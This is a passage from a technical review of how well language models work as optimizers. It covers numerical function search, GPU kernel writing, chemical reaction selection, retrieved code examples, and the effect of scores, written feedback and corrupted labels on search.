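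A smoothly varying score can also lead the search to the wrong place. Redko and colleagues gave language models 50 evaluations per function on two sets of 100 unknown functions of two variables. The functions in one set had many low points, so going downhill from almost anywhere led to a decent result, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat the evolutionary method CMA-ES on 89 of the 100. The functions in the other set came from physical systems and had a best point isolated from the rest, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat CMA-ES on only 40 of them.

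## How much depends on what the model already knows?

DeepSeek-V4-Pro easily beat CMA-ES on one set of unknown functions and lost to it on another, with the same weights and the same number of evaluations. The most likely explanation is that the first set suited the model's prior and the second did not. A prior can suit a task because the model understands the objective and can tell what would raise the score, or because the objective happens to reward what the model tends to write anyway.

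### Understanding the objective, or merely suiting it

Suppose a hotel wants a one-paragraph description of itself, and four different evaluators could score the candidates.

| | Rewards the model's habits | Punishes the model's habits |
|---|---|---|
| **The model understands the objective** | Sound welcoming. | Read as if a hurried owner typed it, spelling mistakes included. |
| **The model does not understand it** | A hidden formula adds a point for every long word. | A hidden formula subtracts a point for every letter "e". |

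When the hidden formula rewards long words, the model's first drafts can score well, so it looks like a good optimizer even though it has worked out nothing about the formula. GPT-4's habit of proposing the point (0, 0) helped it on textbook functions in the same way.

A small test can separate the two effects before any search begins. Let p(x) be the probability that the model writes candidate x when the prompt asks only for a hotel description, and p(x | d) the probability when the prompt also contains d, a description of the objective. The average scores are

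$$A = \sum_x p(x)\,s(x), \qquad A_d = \sum_x p(x \mid d)\,s(x)$$

A, the average score without the description, measures how well the model's default output happens to suit the objective. A_d is the average with the description, so A_d − A measures how much understanding the description helps. If 20 paragraphs average 30 points without the description and 75 with it, understanding adds about 45 points. If both averages are low, the search has to get nearly all its information about the objective from the scores.

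*Searching with Intuition* (Kaashoek, 2025), an MIT master's thesis, studied this question with text tasks that varied in "intuitiveness". The model's performance depended on its intuition for the objective and on how well the objective agreed with its prior. The model could also optimize an objective that the prompt never described, so a description helps but isn't always necessary.

Kaashoek also examines why searches fail. Most of the thesis's experiments use greedy search, so the selection rule could be responsible. But Kaashoek derives conditions under which greedy search is optimal, attributes the failures to the proposer instead, and concludes that they come from a "fundamental inability to take gradient-like steps". In text, such a step would be a small edit that raises the score. Under the rule against the letter "e", for instance, "The hotel has three heated pools" loses six points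 and "Our hotel has three heated pools" loses five. To make this edit deliberately, the model has to infer from earlier scores which feature loses points, then change only that feature. "Fundamental" is a strong word for a result based on models that existed in May 2025, but later work found a similar weakness.

### Unknown functions

Redko and colleagues (May 2026) gave models almost no information about the task. The prompt listed the allowed range of each variable, the best result so far, and earlier points with their losses (lower is better), but it did not identify the function. Three open models, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had 50 evaluations per function.

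The researchers compared them with CMA-ES and two hybrids. In Centaur, CMA-ES proposes each point, the language model may override that point, and CMA-ES learns from the result either way. The other hybrid puts the language model inside a tree search. The table lists wins for the plain language model first, averaged over the three models. Coverage is the area or volume of a ball around all the points tried, as a share of the search space.

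| Functions | Against CMA-ES | Against Centaur | Against tree search | Coverage, plain model | Coverage, CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random formulas, 2 variables | 82–18 | 81–19 | 87–13 | 35% | 45% |
| 100 physical systems, 2 variables | 40–60 | 33–67 | 54–46 | 22% | 71% |
| 48 standard test functions, 2 variables | 26–22 | 23–25 | 29–19 | 26% | 37% |
| 48 standard test functions, 5 variables | 13–35 | 10–38 | 25–23 | 20% | 41% |

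The many low points of the random formulas help the models, but the way Redko and colleagues built the formulas suggests another reason for the wins. The loss is the absolute value of a formula F(x, y). If F is positive in one part of the square and negative in another, the loss is zero along a curve between them. A search then only needs to reach the nearest such curve, rather than one particular point, and adjust the decimals, which favors careful local refinement.

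In the physical tasks, the model must find two hidden numbers, k and b, that reproduce the behavior of a spring, a pendulum, an alternating current, a damped oscillator or an electrical circuit. The loss for each task measures how far the simulated behavior is from the target at 20 moments. The prompt named neither the system nor its equation, so the models could not use what they have surely read about springs.

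The isolated optima, to which Redko and colleagues attribute the defeats on these tasks, are probably only part of the explanation. The spring's equation is a straight line, g = kt + b, so apart from a small added disturbance the loss is a single bowl, and going downhill leads to the answer. A method that loses on such a loss is taking poor steps, the weakness Kaashoek described. Redko and colleagues report only totals for the five systems together, so their results don't show how much each weakness contributed.

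More evaluations did not help the language models catch up. On the five-variable functions, gpt-oss-120b lost to CMA-ES by 37 to 11 after 50 evaluations and by 39 to 9 after 100. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost by 36 to 12 and then by 43 to 5. CMA-ES uses what it learns about the function early on to search better later, whereas the language model's weights never change.

The models also took straighter paths than CMA-ES on the physical tasks. Redko and colleagues divided the distance between a run's first and last points by the total distance traveled, which gives 1 for a straight line and about 0.14 for a random walk of 50 steps. The models averaged 0.68 and CMA-ES 0.17.

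In another test, the researchers gave each model ten random points on a simple bowl-shaped function and asked for five more. The next proposal was always closest to the best point so far. Adding "Optimize like Bayesian optimization!" to the prompt changed nothing, and the models' written reasoning described approximating a gradient. But staying near the best point is sensible on a bowl-shaped function, so this test is weaker evidence of a habit than the coverage figures. Redko and colleagues interpret this habit, too, as a prior. Even without information about the function, a model has general knowledge of optimization, and it defaults to local refinement.

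Stronger models may be less limited by what they already know, since Claude Opus 5 solved two simple functions in tests by Hu and colleagues even when the functions were disguised.

### Familiar and unfamiliar code

Code allows a more practical test, because some programming languages are much more common than others in models' training text. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics chip. Redko and colleagues had models write kernels in CUDA, the widely used language for Nvidia chips, and in TVM IR, the internal format of the compiler project TVM.

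They checked the assumption that TVM IR is less familiar in two ways. It is much rarer than CUDA in The Stack, a large public collection of code. The models were also less sure of their next word when writing it. At each position in the code, the researchers computed the entropy

$$h = -\sum_v p(v)\,\log p(v)$$

where p(v) is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is zero if the model is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. With gpt-oss-120b, it averaged 0.058 for CUDA and 0.099 for TVM IR. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, an 80-billion-parameter coding model, the figures were 0.101 and 0.160. TVM IR had the higher entropy for all seven operations tested.

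#### Five rounds of feedback

The search ran for up to five rounds. A second call to a language model suggested a further optimization if the kernel worked and diagnosed the error if it failed. The 200 tasks came from the benchmark KernelBench, and the researchers ran each at its original size and at a much smaller one. For example, one task multiplied a 2,048 × 8,192 matrix by an 8,192 × 4,096 matrix, and its smaller version multiplied a 128 × 512 matrix by a 512 × 256 matrix. The table gives the percentage of kernels that compiled and produced correct results, averaged over both sizes and both difficulty levels.

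| Model | CUDA, round 1 → 5 | TVM IR, round 1 → 5 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43 → 53 | 47 → 36 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 11 → 20 | 56 → 43 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47 → 64 | 65 → 50 |

For all three models, feedback helped in the familiar language and hurt in the unfamiliar one. Redko and colleagues conclude that a model can use feedback only where its prior is strong enough for the model to interpret that feedback.

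The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differed in more than the language. For CUDA, the model had to translate a program written in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, so many first attempts failed with an error that the next round could repair. For TVM IR, the model started from a program that was already correct but slow, and the instructions forbade returning it unchanged, so each round could break something that worked. The researchers argue instead that a correct starting point should have made TVM IR easier, which makes the decline more telling. The experiment does not settle whether starting from a correct program made the task easier or harder.

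The decline in round 5 also matters less if the search keeps its best candidate, because it would still have the correct kernel from an earlier round. When the best kernel so far is counted, later rounds improved on the first in both languages, and the relative gain was larger in TVM IR. TVM IR, the unfamiliar language, also produced faster kernels in some settings. On the harder tasks at small sizes, 23 to 40 percent of the TVM IR kernels in round 5 were correct and faster than the output of PyTorch's compiler, compared with at most 2 percent of the CUDA kernels.

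The same experiments compared the loop with parallel sampling, in which the model writes five kernels independently and then a sixth after reading the results of all five. The loop did better in every case except CUDA at the original sizes, where the two were about equal.

#### Unusual sizes

TVM's own automatic tuner, MetaSchedule, makes many altered versions of a kernel, runs a selection that a surrogate model predicts will be fast, and updates the surrogate with the results. At the original sizes, the language models and MetaSchedule were about even. At the small sizes, MetaSchedule found the faster kernel in 65 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the language model. Redko and colleagues suspect that the language models propose settings suited to common sizes and that MetaSchedule has no such bias. MetaSchedule ran with its default settings and the language models had five rounds, so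 the two may not have taken the same number of measurements.

To look for the bias directly, the researchers asked gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Coder-Next to write CUDA kernels for three operations at ten input sizes, with 20 kernels per size. The kernels contain settings that affect only speed, such as the number of threads that work together or the size of the tiles a matrix is cut into. The models could choose any values, but they chose the same few at every size. For one operation, 79 to 82 percent of the kernels used 256 threads. Telling the models to optimize for the stated size had no measurable effect, and neither did raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.8.

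These habitual values are often good, but the bias toward them slowed kernels mainly at large input sizes. For a softmax operation (which turns a list of numbers into probabilities) on a medium-sized input of 256 × 4,096, 256 threads was fastest. For the largest input, 1,024 × 16,384, 1,024 threads was best, and the habitual value made the kernel 1.76 times slower. The slowdown was about 1.7 times on the largest matrix multiplications. On the smallest inputs it was only 1 to 3 percent, so this test gives little support to the idea that habitual settings caused the losses to MetaSchedule at small sizes.

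In the last test, the kernel's code stayed fixed and the search covered only numeric settings such as thread count. For 18 workloads, gpt-oss-120b and Optuna's TPE, a form of Bayesian optimization, each had 50 trials. Optuna found the faster setting on 14 workloads. For softmax, 84 percent of the language model's proposed thread counts fell in the lowest part of the range, compared with 14 percent of Optuna's. A language model loses its main advantage over a classical tuner when the search doesn't involve writing code.

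### Chemistry: where the prior is the advantage

The experiments above hid information from the model or used unfamiliar problems. In *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*, MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025) instead gave the model the names of real chemicals that its training data covered extensively.

They used six published data sets in which chemists had already run every combination of ingredients and conditions. An "experiment" was therefore a lookup in a table, and the best possible result was known. One data set covers the Buchwald-Hartwig reaction, which joins a nitrogen compound to a carbon ring using palladium. This set includes 3 bases, 4 ligands (molecules that attach to the palladium and affect how it reacts), 16 starting compounds and 24 additives, which make 4,608 combinations. Each search could run 20 experiments,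 about 0.4 percent of the combinations.

The researchers tested 18 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The prompt listed the options by name and included all earlier results. The model had to analyze the data, state a hypothesis and explain its choice before naming the next experiment. The researchers compared the models with random sampling and six versions of Bayesian optimization, and repeated each search 20 times.

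The names matter because they give the language model information that the simplest version of Bayesian optimization lacks. That version would label four ligands (1,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0), (0,0,1,0) and (0,0,0,1), which are all equally far apart, so a good result with one ligand is no more informative about a chemically similar ligand than about any other. Researchers can add computed properties of each molecule, but in these tests the added properties helped on one data set and hurt on two. The language model doesn't need these properties because it can connect the names to what it has read.

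MacKnight and colleagues found that the leading models matched or beat Bayesian optimization on the five single-objective data sets. The advantage was clearest on two reactions with few good combinations, Buchwald-Hartwig and a reductive amination. On these, the Anthropic and OpenAI models had an effect size (Cliff's delta) above 0.5. Without ties, this means that a language model's run beat a Bayesian optimizer's run in more than three-quarters of pairings. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet on, Anthropic's models did well on nearly every repetition. Bayesian optimization was strong on the two Suzuki data sets, and on one of these even random sampling typically reached a near-perfect result.

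With 20 random draws, the chance of finding at least one excellent combination is 88 percent if a tenth of all combinations are excellent, but 18 percent if only a hundredth are. The model's prior knowledge helps most when good candidates are rare and experiments are few, because there are not yet enough scores to guide the search.

A high score could also come from memory of the published tables. MacKnight and colleagues argue against this because the models did well on amide coupling, a data set they consider too recent to be in the training text. This evidence is only suggestive. The data come from a preprint that first appeared in 2024, and amide coupling is one of the most thoroughly studied reactions in medicinal chemistry, so the models could draw on a large general literature. The source of a high score matters much more to a chemist optimizing an uncommon reaction than to one optimizing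 a common reaction.

#### The reaction the models knew less well

The sixth data set, on the Chan-Lam coupling of certain sulfur compounds, was the exception. Chemists have studied this reaction less. The search also had to raise the yield of one product while holding down another, and the data contain about three conflicting measurements for each combination. Bayesian optimization did better than the language models when the researchers scored each combination by its worst measurement. Some language models matched it when they used the average, and several did better when they used the best measurement. The models may have given too much weight to single lucky results.

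MacKnight and colleagues then put the whole paper that reported the Chan-Lam data into the prompt. Several models improved substantially, and Gemini 2.5 Flash overtook Bayesian optimization even on the strictest scoring. The test shows that a model can use knowledge it reads at the start of a search. But the paper was an unusually generous hint, since its title describes the "Discovery of Optimal Conditions" for this reaction. A chemist working on a new reaction would at best have papers about related ones.

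#### Wide or narrow search

In these tests the language models explored more than the Bayesian optimizers on most data sets, whereas Redko and colleagues found that language models explored less than CMA-ES. MacKnight and colleagues measured how evenly each run spread its choices among the options, using an entropy scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With four solvents, a run that uses each equally often scores 1, a run that splits its choices evenly between two scores 0.5, and a run that never changes solvent scores 0.

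A model can easily vary its proposals when the options are named, because it can try the next plausible solvent. A range of numbers offers no such list. Some models still proposed experiments they had already run, even though the prompt told them not to, and these runs tended to settle early on mediocre results. A few lines of code could reject repeats, and Bayesian optimization has that check built in.

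MacKnight and colleagues recommend language models for well-studied reactions with many discrete choices and few good combinations. For unfamiliar chemistry and for continuous quantities such as temperature, they recommend Bayesian optimization. They didn't test continuous quantities, so that part of their advice rests on other evidence, such as the cases where language models lost to other methods on unknown numerical functions.

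### Supplying the missing knowledge

If a model lacks knowledge, the search program can look it up and put it in the prompt. In *LLM Program Optimization via Retrieval Augmented Search*, Anupam, Shypula and Bastani (2025) did this to make programs run faster. Their library contained 4,080 pairs of C++ programs from programming contests, each a slow program and a faster solution to the same problem.

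The main difficulty is finding a useful pair of slow and fast programs. Suppose a program must answer 100,000 questions of the form "what is the sum of items 200 to 900?" about a list of 100,000 items. Adding up the items afresh each time could take up to ten billion additions. A program that first stores running totals can answer each question with one subtraction, which takes about 200,000 steps in all. A pair that demonstrates this trick would help, but the slow program in the library may solve a different problem, with different variable names and a different layout, so comparing the code itself could easily miss the pair.

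The method therefore compares descriptions. A language model summarizes the algorithm of each program in one sentence, and a second model, ψ, turns the sentence into a list of numbers. If c(p) is the description of program p, the distance between two programs is

$$d(p, q) = \lVert \psi(c(p)) - \psi(c(q)) \rVert$$

The search starts from the slow program and finds the eight library pairs whose slow versions are most similar to it. The proposer receives one pair per prompt and writes one candidate for each. The evaluator runs the candidates on a simulated processor, and the fastest correct one becomes the next starting point. Four rounds use 32 evaluations. The search keeps only one program per round, though Anupam and colleagues call it beam search.

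The test used 973 programs for contest problems that were not in the library. The table gives the average speedup, with 32 candidates per program for every method. A speedup of 2 means the program runs in half the time.

| Method | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Coder | DeepSeek 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 2.31 | 1.73 | 2.89 |
| Examples chosen by similar code, one round | 4.43 | 4.23 | 7.03 |
| Examples chosen by similar code, four rounds | 5.84 | 4.93 | 7.62 |
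| Examples chosen by description, four rounds | 8.03 | 8.70 | 9.18 |

The people who wrote the slow programs later sped them up by a factor of 3.63 on average. Examples roughly doubled the models' speedup even without further rounds, and for DeepSeek 3.2 they accounted for most of the gain. The improvement was broad. With GPT-4o, the share of programs that became at least 10 percent faster rose from 54 percent with instructions alone to 97 percent with the full method.

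The last two rows differ in the number of prompts per round as well as in how the program chose examples. The code-based version generated all eight candidates in a round from one prompt with four examples, while the description-based version used eight prompts with a different example in each. Some of the gain may therefore come from more varied prompts.

Anupam and colleagues think that examples help because ordinary training text contains little information about program speed. But running totals must have appeared many times in GPT-4o's training text. The example may prompt the model to use a technique it has already learned, which would make the problem as much about prompting as about missing knowledge. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because each example both shows the technique and prompts the model to use it.

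Poorly chosen examples can give worse results than no examples. In a smaller test with Python programs and the 2024 model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the researchers measured what percentage of known solutions each program outran. The slow originals averaged 58.7%. Plain instructions without examples raised the average to 77.6%, and examples chosen by description raised it to 87.9%. Examples chosen by similar code raised it to only 69.3%.

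The researchers also tried breaking each pair into small single edits to make the changes easier for a programmer to follow. With GPT-4o, the average edit became 17 percent shorter, but the speedup fell from 8.03 to 6.08. Even when the GPT-4o search chose the fastest program without checking its output, it picked an incorrect one in only 5 of 973 cases with whole pairs and in none with small edits.

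Redko and colleagues also recommend retrieving examples when a model's prior is weak. Their TVM IR prompts already included a long syntax guide with a few worked kernels. Without the guide, the models rarely wrote valid code, and even with it, the share of correct kernels fell from round to round. Thousands of examples pairing a slow kernel with a faster version would help more than a syntax guide, but TVM IR is so rare that someone would first have to collect them. MetaSchedule might produce some of these pairs, because it already finds fast kernels at the sizes where the language models do badly.

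## What does the model learn from scores and written feedback?

A library of examples gives the model knowledge before the search starts. During the search, new information comes mainly from the evaluator, which returns a score, sometimes with an explanation. Researchers have tested how much the extra information helps by removing it or replacing it with false information, then rerunning the search.

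### From a score to a direction

Nie, Kolobov and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers*, sort feedback by how much it narrows down the next change. Suppose a model controls a coffee machine and a customer dislikes the coffee. The customer might just rate it 4 out of 10. If the customer says the temperature is wrong, the feedback is non-directional, because the model can't tell whether to make the coffee hotter or cooler. If the customer says it is too hot, the feedback is directional, because the model can tell that it should lower the temperature.

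Suppose the coffee has five attributes (temperature, acidity, roast, sweetness and cream), and exactly one of them is too high or too low. There are ten possible corrections, and with only a score to go on, trying them in random order takes 5.5 cups on average. If the customer says the temperature is wrong, two corrections remain and the average drops to 1.5. If the customer says "too hot", the first correction goes in the right direction, but the right amount is still unknown. With 50 attributes, the average with only a score rises to 50.5 cups, while the averages with feedback stay the same. A page of text has many attributes, so feedback that points to one of them should help more there than in a problem with two variables.

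A bare score can still yield a direction if the model compares candidates that differ in only one respect. In the summer of 2023, Nie and colleagues tested how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did this on four standard functions of two variables. They chose functions whose minimum isn't at (0, 0), the models' habitual guess. One of the four is the Booth function,

$$f(x,y) = (x+2y-7)^2 + (2x+y-5)^2$$

which is lowest at (1, 3). At (0, 0) its value is 74. With scores alone, the model received only values like this one. Non-directional feedback also named the variable to change, here y. Directional feedback gave the slopes, −34 for x and −38 for y, which means that raising either variable lowers the value.

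Each run had ten steps. Without feedback, GPT-3.5 often missed the minimum, while GPT-4 could use the earlier points to improve gradually. Feedback helped both models, and some of it brought them about as close to the minimum as ordinary gradient descent did. Nie and colleagues show the gap between directional and non-directional feedback only in charts, averaged over ten runs and all four functions, so it is hard to quantify.

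A few lines of code can follow a given slope, so the result is less surprising than it sounds. In a more informative variant without slopes, a separate call to the same model received the past points and suggested how to change the input to have a greater effect on the output. With this suggestion in the prompt, the search did better than with scores alone but worse than with real slopes. So the scores contained some information about direction, and the proposer used it better when another call had stated it explicitly.

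Nie and colleagues also optimized instructions for a model that writes poems with a fixed number of syllables per line (7, 8, 9 or 10). Directional feedback gave the syllable count of a line and whether to raise or lower it. The instructions improved on all four tasks within ten steps. The improvement was steady partly because the search rejected any new instruction that scored worse.

### Preferences with reasons

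A judge can often compare two candidates and explain the choice even when nobody can say how to improve them. *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) builds its search on such comparisons. The evaluator compares each new candidate with the best so far, picks a winner and writes down why. The proposer then receives the best candidate and all the reasons collected so far, including those about candidates that lost. TextGrad, by contrast, normally works from criticism of the latest version only.

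In an example from Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say*, the written feedback explains that one molecule binds better to a protein than another because it forms a salt bridge, an attraction between opposite charges. It also suggests keeping the weaker molecule's large ring and adding a basic amine, a nitrogen group that can carry the charge. If the proposer received only a score, it would learn only which molecule to prefer.

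The main test was molecule design for six proteins. The score combines a simulated binding energy, Vina (more negative is better), with a measure of how much the molecule resembles known drugs, QED, which runs from 0 to 1:

$$s = -\text{Vina} - 10\,(1 - \text{QED})$$

A molecule with a Vina of −11 and a QED of 0.85 scores 11 − 1.5 = 9.5. Lee, Boen and Finn then weakened the feedback in several ways. The table gives the average over the six proteins.

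| What the proposer received | Average score |
|---|---|
| The winner of each comparison, with reasons | 9.91 |
| Only the winner | 8.17 |
| No feedback (independent draws) | 8.13 |
| Reasons shuffled among the comparisons | 7.81 |

For scale, the top 1 percent of a database of 260,155 molecules score at least 8.68, and the best scores 9.89. When the model was told only which molecule had won, it did almost no better than independent draws. Giving it reasons meant for other molecules was worse than giving it no feedback, so the gain came from the content of the reasons, not from the loop itself.

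Almost half of the gap between the top two rows comes from one protein, ADRB1, where the search scored 10.6 with reasons and 5.9 without. On another, CDK2, the gap was only 0.4. Besides explaining the score, the reasons included computed properties of the molecule, details of the simulated binding, and similar compounds from chemical databases. Some of the gain may therefore come from supplying missing knowledge, as with the retrieved C++ programs.

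The researchers also shuffled only some of the reasons, on three proteins, and concluded that performance "degrades gracefully". But on two of the three, shuffling a quarter of the reasons hurt performance more than shuffling half, so results must vary a lot between runs by chance.

To explain why written reasons help, Lee, Boen and Finn compare them to gradients. They show that, under idealized assumptions, the number of steps a search needs doesn't grow with the number of dimensions if it has good directions, but grows exponentially if it has only scores. They offer this as motivation, not as a guarantee for text. Exponential growth is the pessimistic case even for numerical search, because one extra evaluation per dimension is enough to estimate the slope of a smooth function.

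### Diagnostics from the evaluator

In *optimize_anything*, Agrawal, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended their optimizer GEPA from prompts to any text. The evaluator returns a score along with any "side information" it can produce, such as error messages, sub-scores or images. They tested the system on six main tasks, with proposers from the GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.6 generations.

| Task | Side information | Result |
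|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a coding agent on one software library | the agent's actions, edits and test results | Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 98.3% of tasks, up from 79.3% |
| Rules for moving data and scheduling jobs in the cloud | routing decisions, costs, machine availability | 40.2% and 7.8% cheaper than the starting rules |
| A whole agent for ARC-AGI visual puzzles | scores per puzzle, model outputs, errors | 89.5% correct, up from 32.5% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
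| A prompt for competition mathematics | the model's reasoning and the right answer | 60.0% correct, up from 46.7% (GPT-4.1 Mini) |
| CUDA kernels for 31 operations | compiler errors, failed tests, documentation, speed | 87% at least as fast as PyTorch |
| Packing 26 circles into a square | overlaps, boundary violations, a picture | radii add up to 2.636, more than AlphaEvolve's published packing |

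These results show the range of the method but not what the side information contributed. To measure that, the researchers reran several searches with the score alone. On circle packing, the score-only search reached 94 percent of the best result. When the kernels were optimized one at a time, ten of them (about 32 percent) ran at least 1.1 times as fast as PyTorch with side information, compared with four (13 percent) without it. The average speedup was 4.11 with side information and 1.15 without, but the higher average depends on a handful of kernels. Since about two-thirds of the kernels gained less than 10 percent, the others must have averaged a speedup of tenfold or more.

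On a prompt for sorting requests to a building-maintenance service, the side information consisted only of a sub-score for each aspect of the answer. The search reached a validation score of 0.80 within 100 rollouts with sub-scores, but needed about 600 with the total score alone. The final test scores were 86.3 with sub-scores and 82.5 without. Sub-scores are non-directional feedback in Nie and colleagues' sense, because they showed the model which aspect was weak but not how to fix it.

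The circle packing run shows how a diagnosis can lead to a repair. The starting program scored 0.98, and the diagnostics showed that many radii had collapsed. The proposer responded with linear programming, which calculates the best possible radii for fixed centers, given that two radii can't add up to more than the distance between their centers. This raised the score to 2.61. The remaining fault was the position of the centers, so the proposer changed how the program moved them, and the score rose to 2.63 and then 2.636. The score alone would not have shown whether the radii or the centers were at fault.

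#### How much detail?

A summary of what went wrong may not be enough. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, working as a coding agent, improve the harness around gpt-oss-120b for classifying texts. The median candidate scored 34.6 percent when the agent had the code and scores of earlier candidates, 34.9 percent when it also had written summaries, and 50.0 percent when it could open the complete records of every earlier run. Candidates that the same agent wrote independently had a median of 34.0 percent, so scores and summaries together added almost nothing, much like the bare preferences in the molecule test.

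In OPRO, by contrast, the scored history clearly helped. An OPRO instruction is one sentence, so the model can guess which phrase changed the score. Two harnesses may differ in dozens of places, and the model can't tell from one pair of scores which differences mattered.

Knowing where the fault is also helps a model that already knows something failed. *FLARE* (2026) repairs programs using the outcome of running them and a prediction of which line is faulty. On the programming test BigCodeBench, with ten candidates per problem, the pass rate was 59.5 percent with the outcome alone, 58.4 percent with the predicted line alone, and 69.7 percent with both. In *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), Gemini 3 models repaired programs for visual puzzles. They did up to ten points worse without a trace of the program's reasoning to help locate the fault,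 even though they still had the error logs. *Dynamic Adaptation of the LLM Context for Generating Routines with Coupled Semantics* (2026) reports the same tendency on four problems. Removing diagnostic feedback lowered performance by 31 percent on circle packing and by 11 to 28 percent on the others, more than removing any other part of the system.

#### What diagnostics cost

Someone has to decide what the evaluator returns. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that their gains come from side information designed by experts, and that designing it still takes knowledge of the field. Users no longer have to be experts in optimization, but they do have to know, for example, that a kernel's compiler errors and timings are worth reporting.

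Information from related problems can help the search or mislead it. The system can optimize several problems together, using a candidate found for one as a possible parent for another. On 20 randomly chosen CUDA operations, 90 percent of the kernels matched PyTorch's speed after a shared search, compared with 50 percent after separate searches. But sharing lowered the score for packing 26 circles, from 2.636 when that problem was optimized alone to 2.631 in a search shared across 7 numbers of circles and 2.597 in one shared across 11. Kernels for the same chip share useful techniques, while the best arrangement of 26 circles helps little with packing a different number. Withholding the diagnostics lowered the score more, to about 2.48.

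### Is written feedback a gradient?

The ProTeGi and TextGrad papers call a written critique a gradient, and Agrawal and colleagues describe side information as the counterpart of a gradient. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the comparison by corrupting the data behind the critiques.

In real gradient descent, the labels (the right answers in the training data) determine where the search ends. For example, a model with a single adjustable number w, trained to reduce (w − y)², moves w toward the label y at each step. If the right label is 3 and somebody enters 8 by mistake, w ends up at 8. If critiques work like gradients, wrong labels should lead to a bad prompt in the same way.

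Claude 3.7 Sonnet did all the work in the experiment, from answering questions to rewriting the prompt. Melcer and colleagues used three sets of questions:

- GPQA Diamond, which has difficult science questions
- Web of Lies, logic puzzles in which characters accuse each other of lying and the model must decide who tells the truth
- Multistep Arithmetic, which uses invented operators

In each of ten steps, the model answered three training questions, compared its answers with the labels, and worked out how the answers and then the prompt should change. Without validation, the new prompt always replaced the old one. With validation, the model wrote three new prompts, and the best replaced the old one only if it scored higher on 50 validation questions. Each unvalidated setting had 30 runs, but each validated one had only 5 because validation uses so many tokens. The experiments still cost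 about $42,500.

For the corrupted runs, the researchers replaced each right answer with the next option in GPQA, a random answer in Web of Lies, and a number up to 10 away in Multistep Arithmetic. These wrong labels did not significantly lower test accuracy on any dataset. Removing the labels significantly lowered it only on Web of Lies, and only without validation. In a longer test of 100 steps on 30 questions, the prompts did not fit the wrong labels, and they did not overfit when the labels were right. A prompt could list all 30 questions with their answers, but the model didn't write one like that.

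#### What the prompts learned

Melcer and colleagues think the optimized prompts mostly fix the format of the answer and add general instructions, such as reasoning step by step or keeping the answer short enough to finish. The model can discover such advice even when the labels are wrong.

Researchers traced one successful prompt for Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about which characters tell the truth, to see where its advantage came from. "Unknown" is occasionally the right answer in these puzzles, but the model is usually wrong when it answers "unknown". In this run, the feedback came from a second model acting as critic instead of from the answer key. At one step the solver had answered "unknown" for everything, and the critic insisted that three characters all told the truth, although one of them really was undecidable. The next prompt included the false rule that the puzzles always have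 definite answers. When the researchers tested the prompt's eight sections separately, they found that the section with this rule produced the advantage. Prompts based on the true labels gave milder advice, to try several approaches before concluding "unknown", and the model often gave up early anyway.

This case may also explain why missing labels hurt performance but wrong ones did not. Even a random answer in Web of Lies shows the model that the puzzles usually call for a yes or a no. Without labels, nothing in the prompt suggests that "unknown" is a poor default.

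#### How strong is the evidence?

A result that is not significant can mean that there is no effect or that the test was too small to find one. Statistical power is the chance of detecting an effect that is really there. For a large effect, 0.8 standard deviations, it was 79 percent in the comparisons with 30 runs per setting and 12 percent in those with 5. Each dataset had two comparisons of either size between right and wrong labels. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of the four would detect a large harm is

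$$1 - 0.21^2 \times 0.88^2 \approx 0.97$$

and the two larger comparisons alone reach 1 − 0.21² ≈ 0.96. The validated runs therefore add almost nothing to the evidence, although they are closer to how systems like GEPA work. A moderate harm from wrong labels could have escaped all four tests.

The main validated runs with wrong training labels still used correct labels for validation. When the researchers corrupted both sets of labels, the three-stage method's accuracy on Multistep Arithmetic fell (p = 0.024). This is one weak result among six comparisons, but it makes sense because wrong validation labels can lead the search to keep a bad prompt.

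The findings come from one model, and Melcer and colleagues suspect that model generations differ. In 2023, Yang and colleagues saw instructions improve over many steps. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a long, detailed prompt at the first step, and its prompts improved little after the tenth.

### Specific repairs and general advice

Shuffling the reasons ruined the molecule search, while false labels did little harm to the prompts. Both results make sense if feedback matters when it identifies a specific repair and adds little when the gain comes from general advice. "Add a basic amine" is right for one molecule but wrong for the next, so a shuffled reason misdirects the search. "Reason step by step and put the answer in the requested place" is good advice for every question, and the model can give it after reading almost any failure.

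The kind of task does not determine how useful feedback is. Sub-scores sped up a prompt search, and the missing articles listed in GEPA's feedback followed a pattern, so one instruction could correct the problem for many questions. The right answer to a single GPQA question is much weaker feedback. It shows that the model was wrong about, say, a chemical reaction, but an instruction about that reaction would not help with the other questions.

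Feedback on correct answers rarely includes a useful fix. *STEVE* (2026) compared one round of prompt optimization on examples the system got wrong with one round on examples it got right. Optimizing on the wrong answers raised accuracy, while optimizing on the right ones sharply lowered it, probably because a critic asked to improve a good answer suggests changes more or less at random. Many rounds on hard examples alone also became unstable, and accuracy declined. *STEVE* attributes the decline to overfitting, which Melcer and colleagues did not find in their 100 steps. The choice of examples may explain the difference, since a prompt optimized only on hard cases can pick up special rules that reduce accuracy on easy ones.

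Feedback that names the fault is not enough if the model ignores it. In OPT-BENCH, for example, models rewrote failed routes from scratch instead of repairing them.

Anyone running such a search can test whether the written feedback matters by shuffling it, so that the proposer receives comments that belong to other candidates or examples. The evaluator still scores every candidate as usual. If the final score stays the same over enough runs, the comments provide only general advice, and a cheaper evaluator that returns only scores would probably do as well.

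## Does the model explore, or only refine its best candidate?

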